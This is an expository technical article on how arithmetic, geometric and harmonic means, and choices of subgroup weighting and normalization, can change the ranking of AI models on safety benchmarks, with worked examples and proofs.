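# Averaging safety scores across subgroups: how the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means rank AI models differently

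## Per-subgroup safety scores and the three means

A safety evaluation tests how an AI model responds to prompts that could lead it to do harm. Testers send the model a large set of these prompts, and a grader marks each response as safe or unsafe. The prompts normally fall into groups by type of harm, language or the people they concern, and each group gets its own score. These scores are then averaged into one number so that people can compare the model with others.

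The arithmetic mean, the usual average, is the sum of the scores divided by the number of scores. The geometric and harmonic means are the best-known alternatives. The three differ in how far one low-scoring subgroup pulls the average down, so they can rank two models differently on safety from the same test results.

### From graded responses to subgroup scores

A *subgroup* is any part of a test set that gets its own score. In AILuminate, a benchmark from the nonprofit association MLCommons, the subgroups are 12 hazard categories, including violent crimes, hate, privacy, and suicide and self-harm. In the scoring method that Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) describe in *AILuminate*, a panel of language models labels each response as violating the benchmark's standard or not, and human raters check a small percentage of the labels. A hazard's score is the percentage of responses to its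 prompts that are unsafe.

That is a *failure rate*, so lower is better. The *safety score* is 1 minus the failure rate, expressed as a fraction. It is the share of a subgroup's prompts that the model handles safely, so it ranges from 0 to 1 and higher is better. A model that handles 297 of 300 fraud prompts safely has a safety score of 0.99 and a failure rate of 0.01. Some developers publish safety scores instead of failure rates. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, uses a "safe completion rate" as its main measure across safety categories.

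In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 of them (79%) relied mainly or wholly on rates of binary outcomes, such as pass or fail. They consider this a weakness because a pass rate treats mild and catastrophic failures alike, and because it measures how often a model passes on chosen prompts rather than the probability of harm in use. OpenAI acknowledges the second problem in its own test, which it built around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. A safety score of 0.60 therefore does not mean that four users in ten will get a harmful answer. Scores on the same prompts can still show that one model did worse than another, and the averages are used to make that comparison.

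### Why people want one number

Ghosh and colleagues explain that AILuminate has a single top-level grade, from Poor to Excellent, because people without technical training face yes-or-no decisions about whether to release a system, buy it or permit its use. It also gives twelve hazard grades for those who want to know where a system is strong or weak.

Developers also want a single number. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes grouping tests into categories, such as safety and instruction-following, averaging the normalized scores within each category, and then averaging across categories. The Beam team used the result to compare variants of the model and as a "hill-climbing target", a number that engineers try to raise. When engineers use an average as a target, the choice of mean affects the model itself. If the target is an arithmetic mean, a two-point gain in the strongest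 category raises it as much as a two-point gain in the weakest, so engineers will presumably pursue whichever gain is easier.

An average safety score can hide a model's poor performance in one domain. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, a 2025 study covering ten safety domains, found an average safety score of 73.2%, with a standard deviation of 26 points. The six best models all averaged above 83%, but none of them responded safely most of the time in the domain of privacy and impersonation. Yu and colleagues similarly criticize the HarmBench benchmark for reporting one attack success rate across very different kinds of harmful request.

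Publishing every subgroup score is a good idea, but the scores alone don't settle which model is safer when each is ahead on some subgroups. OpenAI's tests with image inputs came close to such a case. GPT-6 Astra generally did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but it did worse on hate, by a margin that was not statistically significant. If the margin had been significant, a reader who wanted an overall verdict would have had to weigh the loss on hate against the gains elsewhere. An average does this weighing by a rule that is fixed in advance and is the same for every model.

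The arithmetic mean can be taken over all samples or over the subgroup scores. Inspect, the testing software of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), supports both. UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* documents a function that reports a score for each category and an overall score. By default, the overall score pools all the samples, as AILuminate's top-level grade does, but users can choose the mean of the category scores instead. Pooling gives more weight to subgroups with more prompts, and the two overall scores agree when all subgroups are the same size.

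### The three means

Suppose a model has safety scores $x_1, \dots, x_n$ in $n$ equally weighted subgroups, all of them above zero. Then

$$\mathrm{AM} = \frac{x_1 + \dots + x_n}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{GM} = (x_1 x_2 \cdots x_n)^{1/n}, \qquad \mathrm{HM} = \frac{n}{\frac{1}{x_1} + \dots + \frac{1}{x_n}}.$$

The arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means each rise when any one score rises, and each lies between the model's lowest and highest score. If all the scores are equal, all three means equal that score.

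The arithmetic mean responds equally to equal absolute changes in any subgroup's score $x$, the geometric mean to equal percentage changes, and the harmonic mean to equal changes in the reciprocal $1/x$. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (Nematallah, 2026) explains this difference for computer architects, who have to summarize a machine's results on many test programs.

Suppose a model scores 0.99 on one subgroup and 0.60 on another, and the weaker score drops to 0.50. The three means differ in how far the stronger score would have to fall instead to lower the average by the same amount. Under the arithmetic mean, it would have to fall to 0.89, because a loss of 0.10 has the same effect in either subgroup. Under the geometric mean, it would have to fall to 0.825, because the weaker score lost a sixth of its value and the stronger one must lose a sixth too. Under the harmonic mean, it would have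 to fall nearly 25 points, to 0.744, because the drop from 0.60 to 0.50 adds 0.333 to the weaker score's reciprocal, and adding 0.333 to 1/0.99 gives 1/0.744.

*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) notes that the arithmetic mean is the default in well-known collections of language-model tests such as GLUE, SuperGLUE and MMLU. Critics have long called it too sensitive to outliers. The geometric and harmonic means are even more sensitive to low outliers, which some test designers want. *ATLAS* (2026), a test of how models handle long texts, uses the harmonic mean so that one bad category sharply lowers the overall score. Scores of 90, 90 and 30 have an arithmetic mean of 70 and a harmonic mean of 54 (the paper gives 50.6, a miscalculation).

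All three belong to one family, the *power means*, with an exponent $p$ that the evaluator sets:

$$M_p = \left( \frac{x_1^p + \dots + x_n^p}{n} \right)^{1/p}.$$

Setting $p = 1$ gives the arithmetic mean and $p = -1$ the harmonic mean. The formula is undefined at $p = 0$ because of the $1/p$, but its limit there is the geometric mean. For $p$ close to zero, $x^p$ is approximately $1 + p \ln x$, so the bracket is approximately $1 + pL$, where $L$ is the average of the logarithms of the scores. As $p$ shrinks, $(1 + pL)^{1/p}$ tends to $e^L$, which is the geometric mean. As $p$ tends to $-\infty$, the power mean approaches the model's lowest score, so judging each model only by its worst subgroup is a limiting case of the power mean.

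### The inequality between them

For any list of positive scores,

$$\mathrm{HM} \le \mathrm{GM} \le \mathrm{AM},$$

and the three are equal only when all the scores are equal. The proof needs one fact about logarithms: $\ln t \le t - 1$ for every positive $t$, with equality only at $t = 1$. Write $a$ for the arithmetic mean and put $t = x_i / a$ for each score in turn. Adding up the $n$ inequalities gives

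$$\sum_i \ln \frac{x_i}{a} \;\le\; \sum_i \frac{x_i}{a} - n \;=\; n - n \;=\; 0.$$

The left side is the logarithm of $x_1 x_2 \cdots x_n / a^n$. Since it is at most zero, the product of the scores is at most $a^n$, and taking the $n$th root gives $\mathrm{GM} \le \mathrm{AM}$. Equality requires $x_i = a$ for every $i$. The other inequality follows from applying this result to the reciprocals $1/x_i$. Their arithmetic mean is $1/\mathrm{HM}$ and their geometric mean is $1/\mathrm{GM}$, so $1/\mathrm{GM} \le 1/\mathrm{HM}$, and therefore $\mathrm{HM} \le \mathrm{GM}$.

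It is important not to read too much into this. The inequality compares three averages of *one* model's scores. It says nothing at all about how two models compare. Replacing the arithmetic mean with the harmonic mean lowers the number of every model whose scores are not all equal, but it lowers some models' numbers much more than others', and a model that loses enough will drop below a rival. (Roughly, the more uneven the scores, the bigger the loss. The exact version of that statement goes by the name of Schur-concavity.)

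### Three models, three winners

Take three models, A, B and C, and test each on three subgroups of 100 prompts. Model A fails once in each of the first two subgroups and 40 times in the third. Model B fails 5, 5 and 34 times. Model C fails 17 times in every subgroup. Model A's averages work out as follows:

$$\mathrm{AM} = \frac{0.99 + 0.99 + 0.60}{3} = \frac{2.58}{3} = 0.860$$

$$\mathrm{GM} = (0.99 \times 0.99 \times 0.60)^{1/3} = 0.58806^{1/3} = 0.838$$

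$$\mathrm{HM} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{0.99} + \frac{1}{0.99} + \frac{1}{0.60}} = \frac{3}{1.0101 + 1.0101 + 1.6667} = \frac{3}{3.6869} = 0.814$$

The same steps for B and C complete the table, with the highest value in each column in bold.

| Model | Safety scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99, 0.99, 0.60 | **0.860** | 0.838 | 0.814 |
| B | 0.95, 0.95, 0.66 | 0.853 | **0.841** | 0.829 |
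| C | 0.83, 0.83, 0.83 | 0.830 | 0.830 | **0.830** |

Each mean ranks a different model first. The arithmetic mean gives the order A, B, C, and the harmonic mean reverses it to C, B, A. The geometric mean gives B, A, C. In every row, the arithmetic mean is at least as large as the geometric mean, which is at least as large as the harmonic mean, but this inequality doesn't help predict how the models rank.

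The same test results rank A and C differently because the arithmetic and harmonic means differ in how much a lead in a strong subgroup offsets a deficit in a weak one. Model A is 0.16 ahead in each of two subgroups and 0.23 behind in the third. In the arithmetic mean, the two leads add up to 0.32, which outweighs 0.23, so A wins. The harmonic mean uses reciprocals, which make A's leads worth 0.195 each, or 0.389 together, and its deficit worth 0.462, so C wins.

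The example is contrived, and some of the margins are tiny. B trails C by only 0.0014 under the harmonic mean, a difference no real test could detect with 100 prompts per subgroup. The underlying differences between models are larger. In the third subgroup, A fails 40 prompts and C fails 17.

Reversals also occur in data that wasn't constructed to show them. Nematallah plotted the arithmetic mean against the harmonic mean of standard speed tests for more than 9,000 computers. The two means were strongly correlated, and for most purposes a buyer could have used either. But one Supermicro machine had a slightly higher arithmetic mean than an NEC machine, while the NEC machine's harmonic mean was 19% higher.

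Nematallah does not regard the choice between such rankings as arbitrary. Statisticians often choose a mean based on how the data are distributed, which makes sense when the numbers are repeated measurements of one quantity and the aim is to find its typical value. When the aim is to rank, the right mean depends on the quantity the buyer cares about. For example, a buyer who wants the machine that finishes a sequence of programs soonest needs an average that orders the machines by total running time, and the arithmetic mean of the running times does this however the times are distributed.

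Safety scores have no obvious counterpart to total running time. Model A has the fewest failures overall, with 42 against 44 for B and 51 for C. But C's worst subgroup scores higher than A's or B's, and an evaluator could care about either total failures or the worst subgroup. When does the choice of mean change which model ranks first, and is there any basis other than taste for choosing a mean?

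## Defining the subgroups, their weights and their scale

Before computing a mean, an evaluator has to decide which prompts form each subgroup, how much each subgroup counts, and what scale to use for the scores. Any one of these decisions can change the ranking of models A, B and C, even if the responses and the type of mean stay the same.

### Dividing the test set

Model A ranks first under the arithmetic mean partly because it scores high in two subgroups and low in only one. Suppose the third subgroup is fraud, and the evaluator splits it into email fraud and phone fraud. If every model keeps its old score in both halves, A's scores become 0.99, 0.99, 0.60 and 0.60, and its arithmetic mean falls from 0.860 to 0.795. B's mean falls to 0.805 and C's stays at 0.830, so the ranking changes from A, B, C to C, B, A even though no model's answers have changed.

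Splitting one of the first two subgroups instead raises A's harmonic mean from 0.814 to 0.852, which is above C's 0.830. An evaluator who had chosen the harmonic mean to penalize A's weak subgroup would find A ahead of C again.

In practice the two halves will rarely have equal scores. If A had handled 10 of 50 email prompts and all 50 phone prompts safely, its fraud score would still have been 0.60, but the split would give 0.20 and 1.00. Replacing two scores of 0.60 with 0.20 and 1.00 leaves the arithmetic mean of the four scores at 0.795 but lowers the harmonic mean from 0.747 to 0.499. Each subgroup's score is the share of its prompts handled safely, so the geometric and harmonic means penalize unevenness between subgroups but not within them. A finer division exposes more of this unevenness but leaves fewer prompts per subgroup, which makes the scores noisier.

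An evaluator can often divide the same prompts in more than one sensible way. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 3,150 harmful prompts that could be grouped by 10 languages or by 18 harm categories. The study tested 61 configurations, each a model with particular sampling settings, and 22 of them failed most often in English. The 16 configurations of xAI's Grok gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. Scores by harm category would hide that gap because each score would combine the languages.

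How much a split matters in real data depends on how closely the subgroups' scores track each other. Zhang and colleagues found that models that refuse one kind of harmful prompt generally refuse the others too. In their factor analysis, a method for finding common causes behind many results, the main factor was 7.37 times as large as the next. Splitting one harm category in a set like that probably wouldn't reorder many models. But the ratio was only 3.31 in a second prompt set, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that scores on different harm categories always track each other closely.

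Near-duplicate subgroups cause the same problem as deliberately splitting a subgroup. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) warns that an average can give too much weight to abilities that several tests measure. One remedy is to give the duplicates less weight. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) points out that benchmark tasks, unlike voters in an election, don't have to be treated equally. In the fraud example, dividing the original one-third weight between the email and phone subgroups restores A's score of 0.860.

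### Weighting the subgroups

With weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$ that add up to 1, the three means become

$$\mathrm{AM} = \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad \mathrm{GM} = \prod_i x_i^{w_i}, \qquad \mathrm{HM} = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i / x_i}.$$

If the third subgroup has weight $w$ and the other two share the rest equally, A's arithmetic mean is $0.99 - 0.39w$, which is higher than C's 0.83 when $w$ is below 0.41. The corresponding limit is 0.35 for the geometric mean and 0.30 for the harmonic mean. With equal weights, $w$ is 0.33, so A ranks higher on the arithmetic and geometric means but C ranks higher on the harmonic mean. A ranks higher on all three means when $w$ is 0.25, and C does when $w$ is 0.45. A fairly small change in the weights can therefore determine which model ranks higher, whichever mean the evaluator uses.

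Equal weighting is simple, but the weights depend entirely on the list of subgroups. Pooling all the responses weights subgroups by number of prompts instead, so splitting the fraud prompts into two groups leaves the pooled score unchanged. But if the test's designers doubled the fraud prompts to 200 and A still failed 40% of them, A's pooled score would fall to 0.795, the same as its equally weighted score after the split.

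A third option is to weight each subgroup by its expected share of real use. This is standard advice in computer benchmarking, where Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, sets each program's weight to its share of the workload. With such weights, the arithmetic mean of safety scores estimates the share of real prompts that a model will handle safely, provided that the test prompts within each subgroup resemble the ones users send. That is a strong assumption for AILuminate. Ghosh and colleagues explain that contractors wrote its prompts to order, because recording real ones would be almost impossible given users' privacy and the nature of the prompts. Weighting subgroups by use doesn't make the prompts within them more realistic.

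Traffic weights also give rare dangers almost no effect on the average. If one prompt in 10,000 asks for help with a weapon, a model that always gives that help loses only 0.0001 from its arithmetic mean. An evaluator who finds that unacceptable can weight by severity instead.

*HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) measures fairness on twelve datasets, weighted by the severity of harm. Most of the datasets test how far a model's answers change with the gender, ethnicity or age of the person concerned. Datasets from medicine, law, recruitment and mental health have weight 3, those from education, recommendation and translation have weight 2, and those from news summaries and general chatbots have weight 1. The weights depend on how hard the harm is to reverse, how vulnerable the affected people are, and how quickly the harm arrives. Six datasets have weight 3, three have weight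 2 and three have weight 1, so the most severe group has two thirds of the total weight (18 of 27), compared with half under equal weighting.

The severity weights have a small effect on the ranking. With equal weights, the twelve published scores average 56.6 for GPT-4.1-mini and 55.5 for o4-mini on a scale of 0 to 100. With severity weights, o4-mini leads by 58.5 to 57.9. Claude 4 comes first either way, and no other pair among the eight models clearly changes places. Mekky and colleagues report a much larger change, in which GPT-4.1 drops from second place, but their column of unweighted scores looks like a mistake. Every figure in it matches the model's score on a single dataset, BBQ, rather than its average over all twelve.

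Mekky and colleagues say that the 3:2:1 weights are value judgments, and that a hospital and a school might reasonably choose different ones. The severity labels can also be unreliable. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) weight errors in medical advice by severity, but they call ratings of severe harm inherently noisy. They count an error as severe only if three physicians all rate it severe, and otherwise move it down a tier.

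Severity can also vary within a subgroup. *MME-Safety* (2026), an image-and-text benchmark, uses GPT-4o to rate the harm behind each prompt from 0 to 10, with 7 and above meaning lethal or catastrophic. About 31% of the prompts fall in the top band and 23% in the lowest, so a single weight per subgroup would count prompts of quite different severity equally.

Severity weights emphasize the same subgroups for every model, because the evaluator fixes them in advance. The harmonic mean gives extra emphasis to whichever subgroup a particular model scores lowest on, even if failures there do little harm. An evaluator who wants to account for both severity and low scores can use a weighted harmonic mean.

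### Averages of averages

Many benchmarks average scores within each family of tests and then across families, as in the *Beam Model Technical Report*. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests how AI agents organize scattered information, does this with three task families, weighted equally regardless of how many tasks each contains.

A nested average that uses arithmetic means at both stages is a weighted average. Each test's weight is 1 divided by the number of families, then divided by the number of tests in its family, so a test in a small family counts for more. *FinTrace* (2026), which evaluates how language models use financial tools, has nine metrics: three that a program computes and six that a language model judges. Claude Opus 4.6 averages 0.940 on the first group and 0.712 on the second. Averaging these two scores gives each computed metric twice the weight of each judged one and yields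 0.826, while the flat average of all nine metrics is 0.788.

That shift of nearly four points barely changed FinTrace's ranking of 13 models. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.974. Kendall's tau, a common measure of agreement between rankings, has this value when one of the 78 pairs of models swaps order. If nesting raises or lowers every model's score by a similar amount, the ranking stays the same.

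In HALF, nesting changes the order of the models near the top. HALF weights individual datasets, and medicine and mental health have two datasets each while law has one, so medicine counts twice as much as law even though both are in the severe tier. The last column below first averages the datasets within each domain, then applies the 3:2:1 weights to the nine domains.

| Model | Equal weight per dataset | 3:2:1 per dataset | 3:2:1 per domain |
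|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 60.9 | 60.7 | 58.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 56.6 | 57.9 | 57.5 |
| o4-mini | 55.5 | 58.5 | 54.7 |

The o4-mini model does well on the medical and mental-health datasets but has the lowest legal score of all eight models. Counting each domain once removes its advantage, and GPT-4.1-mini moves back into second place. The severity weights therefore put o4-mini ahead only when combined with the double counting.

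With nested subgroups, an evaluator who wants a mean other than the arithmetic one also has to decide which stage should use it. If A's second and third subgroups form one family and its first forms another, harmonic means at both stages give A 0.852. An arithmetic mean within the family and a harmonic mean across families give it 0.882, because the inner average has already combined 0.60 and 0.99 into 0.795. If the harmonic mean is meant to expose weak subgroups, it has to be applied at the stage where they are still separate.

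An average also needs a rule for missing results. HALF's formula leaves out any dataset on which a model has no result and averages the rest. Under that rule, A would score 0.99 if nobody had tested it on the third subgroup. *InfoOrgBench* uses a safer rule and reports an average only when a model has results for all three families.

### Dividing by a reference system's scores

Benchmark designers often divide each score by the score of a reference system, so that 1.2 means 20% better than the reference. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, argued that the arithmetic mean of such ratios leads to mistaken conclusions about computers and that the geometric mean avoids them. If the reference system has scores $r_1, \dots, r_n$, then

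$$\left( \prod_i \frac{x_i}{r_i} \right)^{1/n} = \frac{\left( \prod_i x_i \right)^{1/n}}{\left( \prod_i r_i \right)^{1/n}}.$$

The denominator on the right is the same for every model, so the ranking doesn't depend on the reference. With the arithmetic mean, the ranking can depend on the reference, because dividing by $r_i$ before averaging is the same as giving subgroup $i$ a weight proportional to $1/r_i$. The subgroups where the reference is weakest then count most.

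Take a reference system with scores of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.50. The highest value in each column is in bold.

| Model | Ratios to the reference | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.000, 1.000, 1.200 | 1.067 | 1.063 | **1.059** |
| B | 0.960, 0.960, 1.320 | 1.080 | **1.067** | 1.056 |
| C | 0.838, 0.838, 1.660 | **1.112** | 1.053 | 1.004 |

The geometric mean still ranks the models B, A, C. The arithmetic mean's ranking changes from A, B, C to C, B, A, and the harmonic mean's changes from C, B, A to A, B, C. Both rankings reverse because dividing by the reference changes the subgroup weights. In the arithmetic mean, the third subgroup's weight rises to about 0.50, above the 0.41 at which C overtakes A. In the harmonic mean, the weights are proportional to $r_i$, so the third subgroup's weight falls to 0.20, below the 0.30 at which A overtakes C.

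Smith accepted that the geometric mean is consistent in this way but called it "consistently wrong". He argued that a computer should be judged by how long it takes to do a given amount of work, which the geometric mean doesn't track. He used an example from Fleming and Wallace's own paper, with two programs weighted 0.6 and 0.4. Processor X took 20 and 40 units of time, Y took 10 and 80, and Z took 40 and 20. The weighted average times are 28, 38 and 32, so Y is the slowest. The weighted geometric means are 26.4, 23.0 and 30.3, which make Y the fastest. Smith proposed keeping the mean that suits the question, computing it on the original data, and dividing by the reference afterwards, if at all.

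Smith seems right about this. A ranking that stays the same when the reference changes is no use if it ranks the wrong thing, and dividing by the reference at the end keeps the ranking just as consistent under any of the three means. AILuminate divides at the end, taking a model's pooled failure rate over the reference system's, which can't change the order of the models. Their grades can still change, because the reference comes from the best small open models and gets stricter as they improve. A model that fails as often as the reference gets a "Good". If the reference's failure rate later halves, the same model fails twice as often as the reference and gets only a "Fair".

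Fleming and Wallace's argument has less force for safety scores. Running times need some adjustment because a program that takes an hour will dominate the average over one that takes a second, and the lengths of the programs may be arbitrary. Safety scores already share a unit, so an evaluator can average them without dividing by a reference, and the ranking then doesn't depend on one.

Scores in the same unit may still not be comparable, though. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, found that the model Qwen3.6 scored either 85.9% or 59.2% on multiple-choice questions, depending on the scoring method. Both figures are percentages, so an average of the two wouldn't show that the methods differed. The prompts in one subgroup may also be harder than those in another.

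Dividing by a reference score corrects poorly for difficulty, because harder prompts don't lower every model's score by the same factor. In the statistical model that Zhang and colleagues fitted, difficulty lowers the odds of a safe response. If harder prompts cut those odds to a tenth, a score of 0.99 falls to 0.91 and a score of 0.60 falls to 0.13. No single divisor undoes both changes, so it doesn't help that the geometric mean ranks models the same way whatever the divisor.

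### Scaling by the best and worst model

Min-max scaling stretches each subgroup so that the best model in the comparison gets 1 and the worst gets 0:

$$z = \frac{x - \text{lowest score in the pool}}{\text{highest score in the pool} - \text{lowest score in the pool}}.$$

*TML-Bench* (2026), which ranks AI agents on data-science tasks, uses it because the tasks' metrics have different units, and higher values are better on some but worse on others. Safety scores don't differ in these ways, so they don't need it, and using it on them creates two new problems.

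First, a model's result depends on which other models are in the pool. Among A, B and C, scores range from 0.83 to 0.99 in the first two subgroups and from 0.60 to 0.83 in the third. A fourth model, D, scores 0.50, 0.50 and 0.70. The table shows the arithmetic mean of the scaled scores without and with D in the pool.

| Model | Original scores | Pool of A, B, C | Pool of A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|---|
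| A | 0.99, 0.99, 0.60 | **0.667** | 0.667 |
| B | 0.95, 0.95, 0.66 | 0.587 | 0.699 |
| C | 0.83, 0.83, 0.83 | 0.333 | **0.782** |
| D | 0.50, 0.50, 0.70 | – | 0.145 |

Adding D reverses the order of the other three models, even though D comes last by a wide margin. Its low scores widen the range in the first two subgroups from 0.16 to 0.49, which shrinks A's lead over C there to a third of what it was. A developer could exploit this by choosing which weak models to include in a comparison.

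The second problem is that the lowest-scoring model in each subgroup gets a zero, however high its score. In the pool of three, C scores 0.83 in each of the first two subgroups and gets 0 in both, and A gets 0 in the third. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so A and C tie for last and B ranks first with 0.527. *EmoReward* (2026), which uses min-max scaling to compare ways of training a video model, cautions that the scaling can turn small raw differences into large ones. If every model scored between 0.98 and 0.99 on some subgroup, a gap of one prompt in a hundred would count as much as the 23-point gap between A and C on the third.

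HALF avoids the zeros, but its scores still depend on which models are compared. It measures how many standard deviations a model is from the average of the eight models and converts that distance into a number between 0 and 1. Claude 4's 0.81 on one of the medical datasets means that it was about 1.45 standard deviations better than average, not that it was fair in 81% of cases. Adding a ninth model would change the score.

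With fixed endpoints, a model's rescaled score does not depend on the pool. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes rescaling each test so that one chosen reference score becomes 0 and a higher one becomes 1. The Beam team raised the upper reference as stronger models appeared, and warns that averages are directly comparable only if they use the same references. A model that falls below the lower reference gets a negative score, which rules out the geometric and harmonic means.

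Even fixed endpoints weight the tests unequally when the gaps between them differ, because dividing by a smaller gap gives a test more weight. *CoEvoBench* (2026), which tests whether language models can improve AI agents, publishes the weights its references produce. They range from 7.4% to 29.1% across five benchmarks, compared with 20% each under equal weighting.

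## When changing the mean changes the ranking

Models A and C swap places when an evaluator replaces the arithmetic mean with the harmonic mean, which gives A's weak subgroup more weight. The power-mean formula gives the exact size of this increase and leads to quick ways to check whether the choice of mean can change the order of two models. Subgroups have equal weights here unless stated otherwise.

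### Effective weight

The derivative of the power mean with respect to one score $x_i$ measures how fast the average rises as that score rises:

$$\frac{\partial M_p}{\partial x_i} = \frac{1}{n}\, x_i^{\,p-1} \left( \frac{x_1^p + \dots + x_n^p}{n} \right)^{\frac{1}{p}-1} = \frac{1}{n} \left( \frac{x_i}{M_p} \right)^{p-1}.$$

For a given model, $n$ and $M_p$ are the same for every subgroup, so only the factor $x_i^{p-1}$ differs. A subgroup's *effective weight* is how much a small change in its score moves the average, compared with the same change in another subgroup's score, and it is proportional to that factor. The factor is 1 for every subgroup under the arithmetic mean, $1/x_i$ under the geometric mean and $1/x_i^2$ under the harmonic mean.

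For model A, a one-point gain in the subgroup at 0.60 raises the arithmetic mean as much as a one-point gain in a subgroup at 0.99. It raises the geometric mean as much as a gain of 0.99/0.60 = 1.65 points in the higher-scoring subgroup, and the harmonic mean as much as a gain of 1.65² = 2.72 points. The table gives the effective weight of each model's third subgroup as a share of the total.

| Model | Third score | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
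|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 33% | 45% | 58% |
| B | 0.66 | 33% | 42% | 51% |
| C | 0.83 | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The geometric and harmonic means therefore weight the same subgroup differently for different models. Changing model C's scores gradually into A's shows how this can reverse a ranking. The first two scores rise from 0.83 to 0.99 while the third falls from 0.83 to 0.60. At the start all three subgroups count equally, and the two gains (0.16 each) outweigh the loss (0.23), so every mean rises. But in the geometric and harmonic means, the third subgroup's effective weight grows as its score falls. The harmonic mean peaks at 0.835 about a third of the way along, then drops to 0.814, below C's 0.830. The geometric mean peaks later, at 0.840, and ends at 0.838, still above C's. The arithmetic mean rises all the way to 0.860.

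Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026), in *Population-Robust Feature Selection via Generalized Welfare Optimization*, derive the same ratio of weights and apply it to choosing one short questionnaire or set of measurements for several populations, each with its own prediction model. They pick the set that maximizes a power mean of the populations' benefits, and they lower $p$ to protect the populations that benefit least. In a test on predicting current COVID-19 levels in 43 US states, tuning $p$ improved performance in the least-served states by up to 40% with little change in the average. If the subgroups also have fixed weights $w_i$, each subgroup's effective weight is proportional to $w_i x_i^{p-1}$.

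### The penalty for uneven scores

Effective weights describe small changes. Two finished sets of scores are easier to compare by how far each model's power mean falls below its arithmetic mean. We can call this drop the model's spread penalty, since it is zero when all the scores are equal.

Let $m$ be the arithmetic mean and $v$ the variance, which is the average squared distance of the scores from $m$. Write each score as $x_i = m(1 + e_i)$, so that the $e_i$ add up to zero and the average of their squares is $v/m^2$. When the $e_i$ are small, $(1+e_i)^p$ is approximately $1 + p e_i + \tfrac{1}{2}p(p-1)e_i^2$. Averaging removes the middle term and leaves $1 + \tfrac{1}{2}p(p-1)v/m^2$. Taking the power $1/p$ then divides the small correction by $p$, which gives

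$$M_p \approx m - (1-p)\,\frac{v}{2m}.$$

The result also holds in the limit $p = 0$, so the harmonic mean's penalty is about twice the geometric mean's, and both grow with the square of the standard deviation. For a model with an average of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.10, the penalty is about 0.6 percentage points under the geometric mean and 1.1 under the harmonic.

Model A is a hard test for the formula because its scores are far apart. Their variance is 0.0338, so $v/2m$ is 0.0197. The formula predicts a geometric mean of 0.840 and a harmonic mean of 0.821, but the true values are 0.838 and 0.814. The formula underestimates the penalty because it treats high and low outliers alike, while a low outlier lowers these means more than a high one raises them.

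There is an exact version. Gao (2017), in *On a result of Cartwright and Field*, discusses a pair of bounds that Cartwright and Field first proved for the geometric mean and that hold for any exponent from −1 up to 1:

$$(1-p)\,\frac{v}{2\,x_{\max}} \;\le\; m - M_p \;\le\; (1-p)\,\frac{v}{2\,x_{\min}}.$$

Replacing the $m$ in the denominator with the highest score gives a lower bound on the penalty, and replacing it with the lowest score gives an upper bound. For A under the harmonic mean, the bounds are 3.4 and 5.6 percentage points, and the true penalty is 4.6. The bounds hold down to $p = −1$, the harmonic mean, but can fail for lower $p$.

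Suppose model X has a higher arithmetic mean than model Y. Y ranks above X under another mean exactly when X's penalty exceeds Y's by more than the gap between their arithmetic means. As a rule of thumb, we can estimate both penalties from the variances, subtract Y's from X's, and compare the result with the gap. The table makes this comparison in percentage points and gives the exact difference in penalties after the estimated one.

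| Pair | Gap in arithmetic means | Geometric: estimate, exact | Harmonic: estimate, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.7 | 0.9, 1.0 | 1.7, 2.2 |
| A over C | 3.0 | 2.0, 2.2 | 3.9, 4.6 |
| B over C | 2.3 | 1.1, 1.2 | 2.2, 2.5 |

The estimates get five of the six comparisons right. They miss the reversal of B and C under the harmonic mean, where the estimate of 2.2 is just below the gap of 2.3 and the exact figure of 2.5 is just above it. Gao's bounds settle some of the comparisons. A's penalty under the geometric mean is at most 2.8 points, which is too small for C to overtake A. Under the harmonic mean it is at least 3.4 points, so C must overtake A. The bounds don't settle the order of B and C under the harmonic mean, because the gap lies between the bounds of 2.0 and 2.8, so the evaluator has to compute the means.

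A large penalty isn't enough to reverse a ranking, because the rival may also have a large penalty or be far behind. *ProMoral-Bench* (2026) compares ways of prompting models on moral reasoning and safety. One strategy scores 0.392 under the arithmetic mean and 0.224 under the harmonic mean, but switching between the two means moves no strategy by more than one place. The largest move is three places among the 26 models in *ATLAS* and ten places among the 42 compact vision-language models tested in *PRISM-VLM* (2026).

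### The largest gap that a reversal can overturn

An evaluator who knows only the range of the scores can still put a limit on the penalty. Suppose that all of a model's scores lie between $a$ and $b$, with $a$ above zero. For any such score $x$, the product $(b - x)(x - a)$ is at least zero. Expanding it and dividing by $x$ gives

$$x + \frac{ab}{x} \le a + b.$$

Averaging over the subgroups turns $x$ into the arithmetic mean and $1/x$ into $1/\mathrm{HM}$, so

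$$\mathrm{AM} \le a + b - \frac{ab}{\mathrm{HM}}.$$

This inequality appears in a list of relations between means in Sharma, Shandil and colleagues (2004), *Some Inequalities Between Moments of Probability Distributions*. Subtracting the harmonic mean from both sides gives

$$\mathrm{AM} - \mathrm{HM} \le a + b - \left( \mathrm{HM} + \frac{ab}{\mathrm{HM}} \right) \le a + b - 2\sqrt{ab} = \left( \sqrt{b} - \sqrt{a} \right)^2.$$

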